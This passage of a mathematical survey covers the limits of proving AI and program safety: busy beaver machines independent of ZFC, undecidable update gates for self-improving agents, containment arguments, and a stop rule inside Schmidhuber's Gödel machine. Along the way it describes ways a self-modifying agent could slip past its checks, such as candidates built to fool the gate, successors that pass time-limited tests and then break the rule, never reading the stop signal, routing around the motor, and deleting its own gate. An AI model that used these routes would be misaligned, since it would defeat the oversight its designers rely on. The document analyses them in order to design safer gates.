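Researchers measure the size of such programs by the number of states in a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The machine has a head that moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s. For each state and each symbol under the head, a finite table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. The tape starts with all 0s, and halting represents the forbidden command.

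*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit example, a machine with 7,910 states. Yedidia and Aaronson wrote it in a programming language they designed, which compiles to Turing machines. To avoid coding the axioms of ZFC, they had the machine search for a counterexample to a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman. The statement implies that ZFC is consistent, so ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that the machine runs forever. The claim that it does run forever assumes that a stronger theory is consistent. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the machine also relies on a result for which Friedman has published no proof.

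A direct search for contradictions needed fewer states. Stefan O'Rear got the count down to 1,919 and then 748, also in 2016, and Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025. Wade's machine omits the axioms of choice and regularity because they do not affect whether the theory is consistent. Four more records followed within eleven days in October 2026, ending with Vladimir Reshetnikov's machine of 215 states. The last three have formal proofs in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), written with the help of AI models. A 215-state machine is a table of 430 entries, which would fit on a few printed pages.

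On 16 November 2026 a contributor using ChatGPT found a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, another set theory, is inconsistent, as theHigherGeometer (2026) reports. New Foundations is much weaker than ZFC, and ZFC can prove it consistent, so ZFC can prove that this machine never halts and the machine does not break the ZFC record.

### Every five-state program, and most six-state ones

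Work on the busy beaver function studies the boundary between provable and unprovable safety by starting with the smallest programs. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually halts. Anyone who knows BB(n) has a perfect safety test for n-state machines, because a machine that has not halted after BB(n) steps never will.

In 2024, an online collaboration proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and the Coq proof assistant checked all of it (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*). Those machines represent about 17 trillion possible tables, most of which duplicate one another. A translation into Lean, another proof assistant, followed in July 2026, and BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), credits Anthropic's model Claude with much of the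 work. The proof uses no methods beyond ordinary set theory, so ZFC proves the safety of every safe five-state machine.

ZFC cannot determine the value of BB(215). If it could, a record of the 215-state machine running for that many steps without halting would complete a proof in ZFC that ZFC is consistent. The smallest n for which ZFC cannot determine BB(n) is therefore from 6 to 215. Scott Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

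The six-state case is still open. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 unsettled machines on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once, down from 964 on 8 September. It attributes much of the faster progress that month to AI solvers. Simulation alone cannot settle every six-state machine, because one is known to halt only after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, where 10↑↑n is a tower of n tens. In principle, a finite run exposes every unsafe program, but no computer could complete a run that long.

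Some of the remaining machines encode hard problems in number theory. The best known, Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It also keeps a tally that starts at 0, rises by 2 for every even number and falls by 1 for every odd one. The machine halts if the tally ever drops below 0. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, the tally rises by 1/2 per step on average, so a drop below 0 is very unlikely. Researchers call such machines "probviously" non-halting, but nobody has proved that Antihydra never halts.

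*At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes a system based on Google's Gemini models that finds equations for the long-run behaviour of six-state machines and proves them in Lean. The system found such equations for eleven previously unanalysed machines but did not settle whether any of them halts. The paper calls it speculative whether machines of this size come close to unprovability.

A statement can remain unproved for a long time without being unprovable. Yedidia and Aaronson also built a machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is false, and in September 2026 Joseph Shunia presented one with only 120 states. Nobody knew then whether either machine would halt. In November Levent Alpoge and Claude proved the hypothesis, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*, so neither machine halts.

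### What new axioms achieve

With the extra axiom "ZFC is consistent", one can prove in a few lines that the contradiction-searching controller is safe. A Lean user can certify the controller without an extra axiom. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) gives a formal proof in Lean's type theory that ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, is consistent. The proof assumes only the law of excluded middle, that every statement is true or false. ZFC is consistent if ZF is, so the controller's safety follows.

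The certificate offers little reassurance to anyone who doubts ZFC. If ZF were inconsistent, Lean could verify the contradiction too, so Lean's theory would also be inconsistent and would prove the controller safe regardless.

A stronger theory also has a controller whose safety it cannot prove, one that searches for contradictions in that theory. A designer can respond by adding consistency statements repeatedly. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with the axiom "Tₙ is consistent". Adding a consistency statement for the union of all these theories starts a further series, and the process continues through the infinite ordinals. In 1939 Alan Turing proved that every true Π1 sentence, and so every true safety claim, can be proved in some such sequence by one step beyond the first union.

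The proof depends on how the union is described. Let φ be the claim that a certain controller never breaks its rule, and let U be the union of all the theories listed by the following program. At step n, the program tests the controller on every input string of up to n symbols. It lists Tₙ if it finds no violation, and otherwise lists the theory "U together with the axiom that U is consistent". This definition is circular, but a standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.

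The theory that consists of U and the axiom that U is consistent proves φ. If φ were false, the program would have listed this theory at some step, so U would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, U would then be inconsistent, which contradicts the axiom.

Every step is valid, but the proof gives no information about the controller. If φ is true, U is the union of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and all its axioms are true if ZFC is sound. If φ is false, U is inconsistent, and the same proof still derives φ. A designer must already know that the controller is safe to know that the program describes the intended union.

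### Complexity is not the obstacle

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that sufficiently complex behaviour cannot be proved safe. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Hasan encodes a single interaction with an AI system as a string x, which contains the system's input, its output and the policy the output must satisfy. P(x) means that the output satisfies the policy. By Hasan's theorem, any sound theory whose theorems a computer can list proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" when n is sufficiently large.

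The proof adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose a theory proves, for some x, that no program of 1,000,000 bits or fewer prints x. A program can search the theory's proofs for the first statement of this form and print the x it mentions. This program has to contain the axioms, a search routine and the number 1,000,000, which might take 100,000 bits in all. It would then print an x that the theory proved no program that small can print, so the theory would have proved a falsehood, which a sound theory cannot do.

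The argument does not depend on what P(x) says. The theorem would still hold if P(x) meant "x has an even number of digits", because the unprovable part is the claim about complexity. Proving P(x) alone can be routine. Suppose the policy limits a car to 50 km/h, and x contains a camera image with a million bits of random noise and the output "40 km/h". K(x) is around a million, but the proof of compliance only has to compare 40 with 50. Whenever a computer can decide compliance, every true case can be proved even in Robinson arithmetic by writing out the calculation.

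Hasan's corollary goes further than the theorem, stating that no fixed verifier of this kind can certify all compliant instances above any given complexity. The speed limit is a counterexample, and it meets Hasan's assumption that compliant instances are plentiful. If the policy instead concerns everything a program will ever do, some true cases are unprovable, but not because they are complex. With a million random bits added to each program as a comment, ZFC still cannot prove the contradiction-searching controller safe, while the one-line invariant still works for the original motor program.

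As a remedy, Hasan proposes that each output carry its own proof of compliance. This is a sensible design, but a verifier can accept only proofs that exist in its theory. If the corollary were correct, some compliant outputs would have no such proof.

### Trust as an extra premise

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no system that judges programs can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. A system is trusted if people assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it has some chance of solving any problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

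One version of the theorem concerns harmful behaviour. Let A be a system that always finishes its analysis and does no harm while running. Let D be a program that runs A on D's own code, does something harmful if the verdict is "harmless", and otherwise stops. If A is accurate, it cannot return "harmless" for D, because D would then do harm. D therefore stops without doing harm. Anyone who accepts that A is accurate can prove this, but A itself must return no verdict on D.

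The proof is correct, but the humans reach their verdict by assuming that A is accurate. A can also establish that if A is accurate, then D is harmless, but it cannot assume its own accuracy and give the verdict. A second AI system that trusts A can certify D as easily as a person can. Likewise, if a program consults a human expert and does the opposite of what the expert predicts, a machine that trusts the expert can judge the program, but the expert cannot. The theorem therefore does not show that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan say they do not claim strict human superiority. Nor does it show that accurate, trusted systems are dangerous, since A's only failure is that it abstains.

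Panigrahy and Sharan consider training a new system to handle D and point out that the same construction then yields a new D for that system. Adding consistency axioms leads to the same regress. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit of T steps, much like the one in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. That version does not depend on incompleteness, because running the program for T steps gives the answer.

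### Programs with a practical purpose

The record-holding machines, from 7,910 states down to 215, were deliberately designed so that their safety would be unprovable. There seems to be no documented case of a safety claim independent of ZFC for motor controllers, operating systems or other software that does not act on the proofs of a theory.

A correct checker for ZFC proofs, by contrast, is useful software, and "this checker never accepts a proof of 0 = 1" is equivalent to the consistency of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that claim. It also cannot prove the safety of an agent that installs any successor submitted with a ZFC proof that the successor and all its descendants obey the stop rule. If ZFC is consistent, the conclusion of every such proof is true and the agent is safe. If ZFC is inconsistent, someone could submit a harmful successor with a valid proof. So this agent,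 like the contradiction-searching controller, is safe exactly when ZFC is consistent.

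## A gate that must judge every proposed update

An update gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change to an agent. A gate is sound if it accepts no bad change and complete if it rejects no good one. One example is a gate that accepts any successor submitted with a ZFC proof of its safety. If ZFC is sound, this gate is sound too, but it is incomplete because some safe successors have no such proof. Most gates in use today are test suites, automated reviewers or reward models (models trained to score the output of other models), not proof checkers. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proved that if agents can be arbitrary programs, no automated gate that always reaches a verdict is both sound and complete.

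### A candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

The model represents the current agent as a program with code number p and a proposed update as a program with code number q. A score J gives the true quality of each program and need not be computable. The gate V must halt on every pair (p, q) and output 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". It is sound if V(p, q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p), and complete if J(q) > J(p) implies V(p, q) = 1. A "bad" change is therefore any change that does not increase J, even a harmless one.

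For the proof, let J be 1 for a program that halts on input 0 with output 1, and let J be 0 for every other program. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. On input 0, the candidate q does the following:

1. It computes V(p, q).
2. If the verdict is "accept", it outputs 0.
3. If the verdict is "reject", it outputs 1.

The candidate q has to refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. Since V always halts, so does q. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete.

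The same construction works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. For the motor rule, the candidate would run the gate on its own code and turn the motor after a stop signal only if the gate accepted that code.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem, because once p is fixed, "better than p" is a property of what q computes. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that exploits the gate's verdict. They regard it as the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which a system learns to satisfy its evaluator instead of improving.

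Every gate misjudges some candidate, but no single candidate is misjudged by every gate. The program q was built so that V misjudges it, and a different gate can simply run q until it halts. If V rejected q, the finished run proves that q outputs 1, and even Robinson arithmetic can verify this, so q has a certificate although V misjudges it. The fact that no algorithm judges all programs correctly therefore does not imply that a particular program has no certificate. Even the contradiction-searching controller lacks a certificate only in particular theories, such as ZFC.

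### Searching, randomness and secrecy

A gate might have an easier job if it only had to find one good update instead of classifying every proposal. Moser and colleagues define a searcher that receives the current program p and the code of a generator that lists proposals. If the list contains a proposal that improves on p, the searcher must return one. Otherwise, it must report that it found none.

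No searcher can always succeed at this either. Consider a generator whose first proposal, q, runs the searcher on p and this same generator. Every other proposal is a copy of p. If the searcher returns q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement on p. If the searcher returns anything else, or nothing, then q outputs 1, and the searcher has missed the only improvement on the list.

Randomness does not help. Suppose a gate flips coins, halts however they land, and gives the wrong verdict with probability at most 1/3 on every pair. It can use only a limited number of flips on any one pair, so an ordinary program could try every sequence of flips and adopt the more common verdict. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which cannot exist. This result assumes the error bound holds for every possible pair, whereas a gate with an error budget limits its mistakes over the updates it actually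 receives.

Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for an attacker to construct q, but q still exists. A proposer can also learn to predict a secret gate from its past verdicts. A gate with memory has the same problem, because in each memory state it is an ordinary gate with its own bad candidate. The theorems do not cover gates that consult people, although a program can also do the opposite of what a person predicts.

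### Bounded tests and a falling true score

A sound and complete search is possible if time and the number of proposals are limited. Let the bounded score of a program be 1 if it outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. A searcher can take the first B proposals, skip any that the generator is too slow to produce, run each of the others for T steps, and return the first whose bounded score beats that of p. This search always ends. It returns only programs that improve the bounded score, and it finds one whenever one exists within its limits.

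The candidate q no longer defeats the searcher, because q would have to run the searcher to do so. That takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0. The limits may differ from case to case, provided the searcher can compute them in advance.

This guarantee covers only the bounded score. A successor that obeys the stop rule for T steps and breaks it at the next would pass any test that ends at step T. Moser and colleagues also describe a decline that needs no deception. Suppose an agent has six tasks, and the gate counts those that it solves within a time limit. Each update speeds up one task and ruins another:

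| Version | Solved in time (bounded score) | Solved late | Failed | Solved in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all three updates, although the agent ends up solving half as many tasks as before. A test with a longer limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one from time to time. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

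### Whether safety survives the next change

Some authors draw much broader conclusions from undecidability. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) discusses the case of self-modifying agents in more detail in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*.

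A correct safety certificate for one version of an agent may not apply to the next, so Gumbau Mezquita studies whether safety persists across updates. Let Φ be a computable function that turns the code of each version into the code of the next, and let P be a requirement on what a program computes. Φ preserves a program's status if the program satisfies P both before and after the update, or violates P both times. The main theorem is that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide which programs have their status preserved. One condition is that Φ turns at least one compliant program into a non-compliant one. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "Φ preserves this program's status".

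Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even when one version is known to be compliant, no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be. On this view, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and such a system is no longer general. If this were right, a designer would have to choose between lasting proofs of safety and continued self-improvement.

The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it, and the paper's own example is a counterexample. In that example, P is "answers every input", and Φ keeps a program's answer to input 0 while deleting all its other answers. No program answers every input after this change, so if the current version is known to comply, an algorithm can correctly predict that the next will not. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary current version complies, but Rice's theorem already established that.

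The weaker claim that no algorithm can predict the safety of every successor does hold. Suppose each current version obeys its rule and outputs the code of some program a on input 0. Its successor runs a and breaks the rule exactly when a halts. An algorithm that predicted whether each successor would be safe could therefore solve the halting problem. Again, the result rules out only a method that works for all programs of this kind, and particular lines of descent can still be proved safe.

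For example, suppose an agent answers every input with its version number, and P requires it to answer every input, but never with "fault". Let Φ add 2 to an even version number and replace an odd one with "fault". This Φ meets the conditions of the theorem, since it turns every odd-numbered program into one that violates P. An agent that starts at version 0 goes through versions 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, but a one-line induction proves that every version complies. The even-numbered versions form a closed set, like the set G for the motor program.

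Gumbau Mezquita also considers having a second AI system supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor must be at least as expressive as the system it audits, and so must itself be a general, self-modifying system. No algorithm can then decide in general whether the supervisor will remain reliable after its next change. A finite chain of supervisors always has an unsupervised system at the top, and in an infinite chain the problem recurs at every level. Gumbau Mezquita applies this argument to scalable oversight, including debate between AI systems.

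The theorem about towers assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, but a proof checker can stay fixed. The agent can find the proof that a successor is safe, which may take great ability. The checker only has to check the finished proof mechanically, which does not require simulating the agent.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that a weaker supervisor has blind spots, because for any finite set of test inputs, some agent behaves well on all of them and badly elsewhere. This is true of supervisors that only observe behaviour, but a supervisor can also read the code. The invariant for the motor program covers infinitely many input sequences in a few lines. Gumbau Mezquita is right that an agent acts without a certificate if it starts running its new code before the check is finished. The agent can avoid this by waiting, which delays the update.

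### Containment and programs built to be checked

An earlier argument concerns outside control of a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more capable than any person. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) defines containment as blocking a program when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and letting it run otherwise. The paper proves that no algorithm can always predict harm, using the same reduction from the halting problem as for motor controllers, with harm to people in place of the forbidden motor command.

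To apply the result to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate every Turing machine and that its input includes the state of the world. They accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change require a machine without such restrictions. Their argument depends heavily on this assumption, since they acknowledge in summarizing the halting problem that some programs can be predicted.

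*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, engineers need to predict only the particular programs they build, and they can write those programs so that they are easy to check. CSER adds that an AI system could exceed human abilities without running arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff made a similar reply to Rice's theorem in a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI, arguing that a designer can choose only programs whose properties are provable.

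The designer does not even have to forbid arbitrary subroutines. Suppose a controller runs any program it receives, but checks the stop flag before executing each motor command, using code that those programs cannot alter. This controller can simulate every Turing machine, and the invariant from the motor example still proves that it obeys the stop rule. The proof holds because no program can reach the motor without passing the check. Such a check is harder to write for "harm" than for a motor command, but the difficulty comes from specifying harm, not from the halting problem.

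*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) states the limit more carefully than its title suggests. It says the hardness results limit the prospects for a general procedure across open-ended conditions, but do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

### Architectures that always halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting which programs designers build. It assumes that a computable judge can decide whether any given output is acceptable for any given input. Even with such a judge, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model always produces acceptable outputs. Designers can instead start with a finite set of components and operations that provably satisfy this requirement, and build only from those. They can build infinitely many models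 this way, each with a proof that it satisfies the requirement.

Halting is the main example. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers halts. If inputs have L bits, a checker can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each result, but this quickly becomes impractical as L grows. It takes less computation to apply the judge while the network is in use and replace each rejected output with a harmless one that the judge accepts. The filtered system then produces only outputs that the judge accepts, whatever the network does.

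Melo and colleagues go too far when they write that a halting guarantee makes other properties decidable. This is true for inputs of a fixed length, but when inputs can be arbitrarily long, Rice's theorem applies even to programs that always halt. They do acknowledge that decidability guarantees neither alignment nor a practical check.

They also recognise that an agent which calls a halting model in a loop may run forever. They propose a global counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. For a self-modifying agent, the counter, like the stop flag, must survive each replacement of the code, because successors that each restart the count at zero might never reach the limit. They also suggest a utility function that penalises running time, which gives the agent a reason to stop but, unlike the counter, does not force it to. Self-modification also complicates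 the output filter. If an output is a successor's code, the judge has to assess a program and therefore acts as an update gate.

Gumbau Mezquita's answer to Melo and colleagues relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, and it can represent a computer with limited memory.

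The proof assigns to each Turing machine M a sentence that describes a complete run of M ending in a halt. The objects represent moments and tape cells, and the relations give M's state, the position of its head and the symbols on its tape. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when M halts, so its negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore also list all the machines that never halt, which no algorithm can do.

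Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that a checker can check any single finite system by exhaustive search, though in the worst case the search is impractically long. But a self-modifying agent might turn itself into any finite configuration, so the guarantee must hold for all of them, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a general method for checking whether it does.

This shows that separate checks of ever larger systems do not give a guarantee for every size. However, a single proof can cover every size, and the theorem does not rule out such proofs for particular sentences. For example, "Every non-empty finite queue has a last member" has a short proof by induction. The invariant for the motor program does not refer to memory size, so it also holds for a controller with any amount of extra memory. Melo and colleagues use this kind of proof to argue that every finite stack of halting layers halts.

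### Who checks the checker

A gate that demands proofs is only as reliable as its proof checker. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that every verifier needs another to verify it, so confidence in a proof can grow but never reach 100%. Letting a verifier certify itself does not end the regress, because a faulty one may approve itself. The chain usually ends with a person, whose mind nobody can verify. Yampolskiy concludes that an AI system is unverifiable, because it can act as a verifier and no verifier is certain to be correct.

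The regress affects all knowledge that depends on proof or calculation, including simple sums that an algorithm can settle, so it has no special connection to incompleteness or self-modification. Yampolskiy accepts that the argument applies to itself, and expects probabilistic methods to provide as much assurance as people are willing to pay for. The regress is a good reason to keep the checker small and to use several independent ones, but it does not show that a proof of an agent's safety is worth less than a proof of anything else.

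### What a sound gate gives up

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that rejects everything is sound. A more useful gate accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that a fixed, sound theory can verify. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate fails to accept infinitely many improvements. Part of the difficulty with their score is that proving a successor is better also requires proving that the old agent's program never outputs 1, and there may be no such proof if that program runs forever.

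The difficulty with the stop rule lies in the successor. Because no computer can list all the safe programs, a sound gate must fail to accept infinitely many of them. If it failed to accept only finitely many, someone could complete the list by adding those to the programs it accepts. No sound gate is the best one, because each rejects the safe candidate built against it. Adding that candidate as a special case makes a better gate, but the new gate rejects another safe candidate. A limit on proof length excludes still more programs, which Gumbau Mezquita counts among the drawbacks of requiring proofs.

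These losses are smaller when measured in behaviours instead of programs. The candidate that defeats V by outputting 1 behaves the same as the plain program "output 1", which a gate can easily accept. For the stop rule, a designer can place any controller inside a wrapper that records the stop signal and discards every later motor command. The wrapped controller is provably safe. If the original was safe, the wrapper discards nothing, so the motor receives the same commands as before. This works even for the contradiction-searching controller and needs no new axiom. An agent that rewrites itself must not be able to remove the wrapper.

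So a gate that requires proofs of the stop rule need not exclude any safe pattern of motor commands, although the wrapper takes some extra computing time. It may still be impossible to prove that the wrapper never interferes, and hence that the wrapped agent still does its job.

No wrapper can do the same for the requirement that a program answer every input. For any sound theory whose axioms a computer can recognise, a computer can also list the programs that the theory proves will answer every input with a number. Let d be the program that answers each input n with one more than the nth program's answer to n. Since the theory is sound, every program on the list always answers, and so does d. But d differs from the nth program on input n, so no program that behaves like d is on the list. A gate that requires a proof in this theory therefore rejects every program that behaves like d.

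## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed the Gödel machine as a general problem solver that may replace any part of its own software once it has proved that the replacement raises its score. The gate that requires this proof is part of that software, so the machine may replace it under the same condition. The details below follow the December 2006 revision.

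### The software and its axioms

The machine runs in discrete steps from t = 1 to its final step, t = T. Its state s(t) is everything in its memory at step t, and Env(t) is the state of its environment. In the memory, *time* holds the step number, *x* the latest input, *y* the output and *p* the software. The hardware updates *time* automatically, but *x* changes only after the software requests an input.

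At the start, *p* contains two programs that run side by side. One is a problem solver, which can be any learning algorithm and acts on the environment from the first step. The other is a proof searcher. The score is a utility function u, typically the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(time) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

The proof searcher works in a theory A, whose axioms are stored in *p*. Schmidhuber divides them into six groups:

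- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory. One example is that the instruction pointer goes up by 1 unless the program jumps.
- Reward axioms assign values to inputs and costs to computation and outputs.
- Environment axioms limit how the environment can respond, for instance to a given set of probability distributions.
- General axioms cover arithmetic, probability and strings of symbols.
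- Initial-state axioms give the contents of the memory at step 1, including *p*.
- Utility axioms define u.

The software can contain its own full description because a program can refer to its own code.

### How the machine builds a proof

The searcher does not go through proofs in order of length. It tests programs that write proofs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, because a short program can write a long proof. Only six instructions affect the proof or act on it:

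| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| get-axiom | Adds an axiom to the proof |
| apply-rule | Applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines and adds the result |
| delete-theorem | Removes a line to free memory |
| state2theorem | Adds the current contents of some part of the memory as a theorem |
| set-switchprog | Selects a replacement program, called *switchprog* |
| check | Tests whether the last line justifies running *switchprog* and, if so, runs it |

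Every line of a proof is an axiom, an observation or a valid consequence of earlier lines, so the machine needs no separate proof checker. The observations let the machine use its inputs and the results of earlier computations in its proofs. To avoid recording a falsehood, the instruction state2theorem does not read memory that might change during the reading.

The searcher gives each proof technique w a weight P(w) and a share of the running time proportional to it. If w needs f steps to write a useful proof, the searcher finds that proof within a small multiple of f/P(w) steps. This is the best possible order of growth in f, but the constant factor, about 1/P(w), can be enormous. With ten possible instructions, a technique of fifteen instructions can have a weight of 10⁻¹⁵. Schmidhuber hopes the machine will find a rewrite that speeds up the search.

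### The target theorem

To run *switchprog*, the machine must prove a target theorem about some future step t₁:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The notation s ⊕ (b = 1) means the state s with the bit b set to 1. The left side is the expected score if the machine hands control to *switchprog* at t₁, and the right side is the expected score if it continues with *p*. The step t₁ must be in the future because checking takes time. When *check* finds a target theorem with enough time left, it sets the switch bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and starts *switchprog*. The new program can then rewrite everything except the parts reserved for the hardware, such as *time* and *x*.

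The value of continuing with *p* includes the effects of later rewrites, because *p* includes the proof searcher. Suppose the present solver would earn 100 over the rest of the machine's life and a candidate would earn 120. If the searcher would soon find and install a program that brings the total to 150, continuing is worth 150. The target theorem for the 120-point candidate is therefore false, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it and keeps searching.

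This implies Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, which states that if A is consistent, every switch the machine makes has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The left side of the target theorem also covers the whole future, including any changes the new program later makes to itself. One proof therefore covers improvements to the solver, to the searcher that improves the solver, and so on.

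"Globally optimal" has a narrow meaning here. A program worth 1,000 points may exist, but if the searcher could not find it before step T, the machine is right to accept the 120-point candidate. The theorem also requires the axioms to be true, which is a stronger assumption than consistency. Suppose a reward axiom states that pulling a lever earns 1,000 points, when in fact the lever does nothing. A can still be consistent, and the machine can prove that it should switch to a program that only pulls the lever.

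Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that replaces > with ≥, so the machine changes itself as soon as it proves that the change will not make things worse.

### The stop rule in a Gödel machine

A safety rule can enter this design through the utility function, with axioms that define its terms. For the motor rule, a designer might add a reward axiom that subtracts a million points for each motor command after a stop signal. But u is an expected value, so extra reward can outweigh a small risk of a violation. A rewrite that adds 100 points counts as an improvement if its chance of causing one violation is below 1 in 10,000.

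Schmidhuber allows any utility function that the machine's language can express, so a designer can avoid this trade. Let u be −1 if any input sequence the axioms allow leads to a violation, and otherwise let it be the expected total reward, which we can assume is never negative. Continuing is then worth at least −1. If the machine proves that switching is worth strictly more, switching is worth more than −1, so no violation can follow until step T, whatever the new program installs later. A proof of the target theorem therefore serves the same purpose as the closed set G in the motor example.

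The relaxed version loses this guarantee. If the present software might break the rule, continuing to run it is worth −1, so every rewrite counts as no worse, however dangerous it is. In both versions, the designer needs a separate safety proof for the original solver, because it acts before the machine has proved anything.

The wording of the rule can also leave a loophole. Suppose the rule forbids motor commands after *x* has held the stop signal. Since *x* changes only when the software requests an input, a rewrite that never requests another input will never receive a stop signal. It can run the motor forever without breaking the rule as written, and if motor work earns reward, the machine may be able to prove that this rewrite is an improvement. The rule should therefore refer to the button in the environment, with axioms that connect the button to *x*.

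The rule should also refer to the motor's movement, not only to commands in *y*. Schmidhuber notes that a machine with a hundred-year life might spend ten years building faster hardware if it can prove that this is worthwhile. The new hardware could turn the motor through another wire. Even if the rule refers to the real button and the real motor, the machine still has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. The five corrigibility requirements address that problem separately.

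The machine can rewrite its utility function, its axioms and its target theorem, but only if it proves that the change is an improvement by its current utility function. This rule prevents it from adopting a utility function that gives huge rewards for nothing. But the machine can also rewrite the code that enforces the rule. Schmidhuber says it may delete its proof searcher if repeating one action forever earns the most reward.

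A motor controller could likewise replace itself with a simple program that has a stop flag and no gate. If the axioms are true, the original proof still guarantees that this program obeys the rule. But if the designer made a false assumption, for example that the memory never loses a bit, the machine no longer has a searcher that could find a repair. A designer who wants protection that does not depend on u can put the flag and the check in hardware that *switchprog* cannot rewrite, just as it cannot rewrite *time*.

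### Improvements that the machine ignores

Schmidhuber accepts that incompleteness limits the design. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove from A, and with limited resources it must also ignore those whose proofs it cannot find in time. For some environments and utility functions, it can never prove any target theorem. He argues that Rice's theorem matters less, because it concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a typical machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime.

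Schmidhuber answers the worry about incompleteness by saying that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". This is true of people who accept only proofs from the machine's axioms, but people also adopt new axioms, such as the consistency of ZFC. The machine may add theorems that it can already derive to its axioms, which speeds up its proofs but does not let it prove anything new. To adopt a stronger theory, it would first have to prove from its current axioms that doing so would be useful.

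People also act on evidence, as did Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm, which measured how much reward a learner earned after each self-modification and undid changes that were not followed by faster gains. The Gödel machine can reason about the probabilities of events in its environment, but *AI reflection problem*, a forum thread, points out that it assigns no probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. By this account, it could not even provisionally adopt RSA encryption without a proof that RSA is unbreakable.

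Rejecting unproved improvements is the right policy for safety if the current software is already safe, but if that software breaks the stop rule, the machine will also reject any repair it cannot prove beneficial.

### The objection from the machine's own theory

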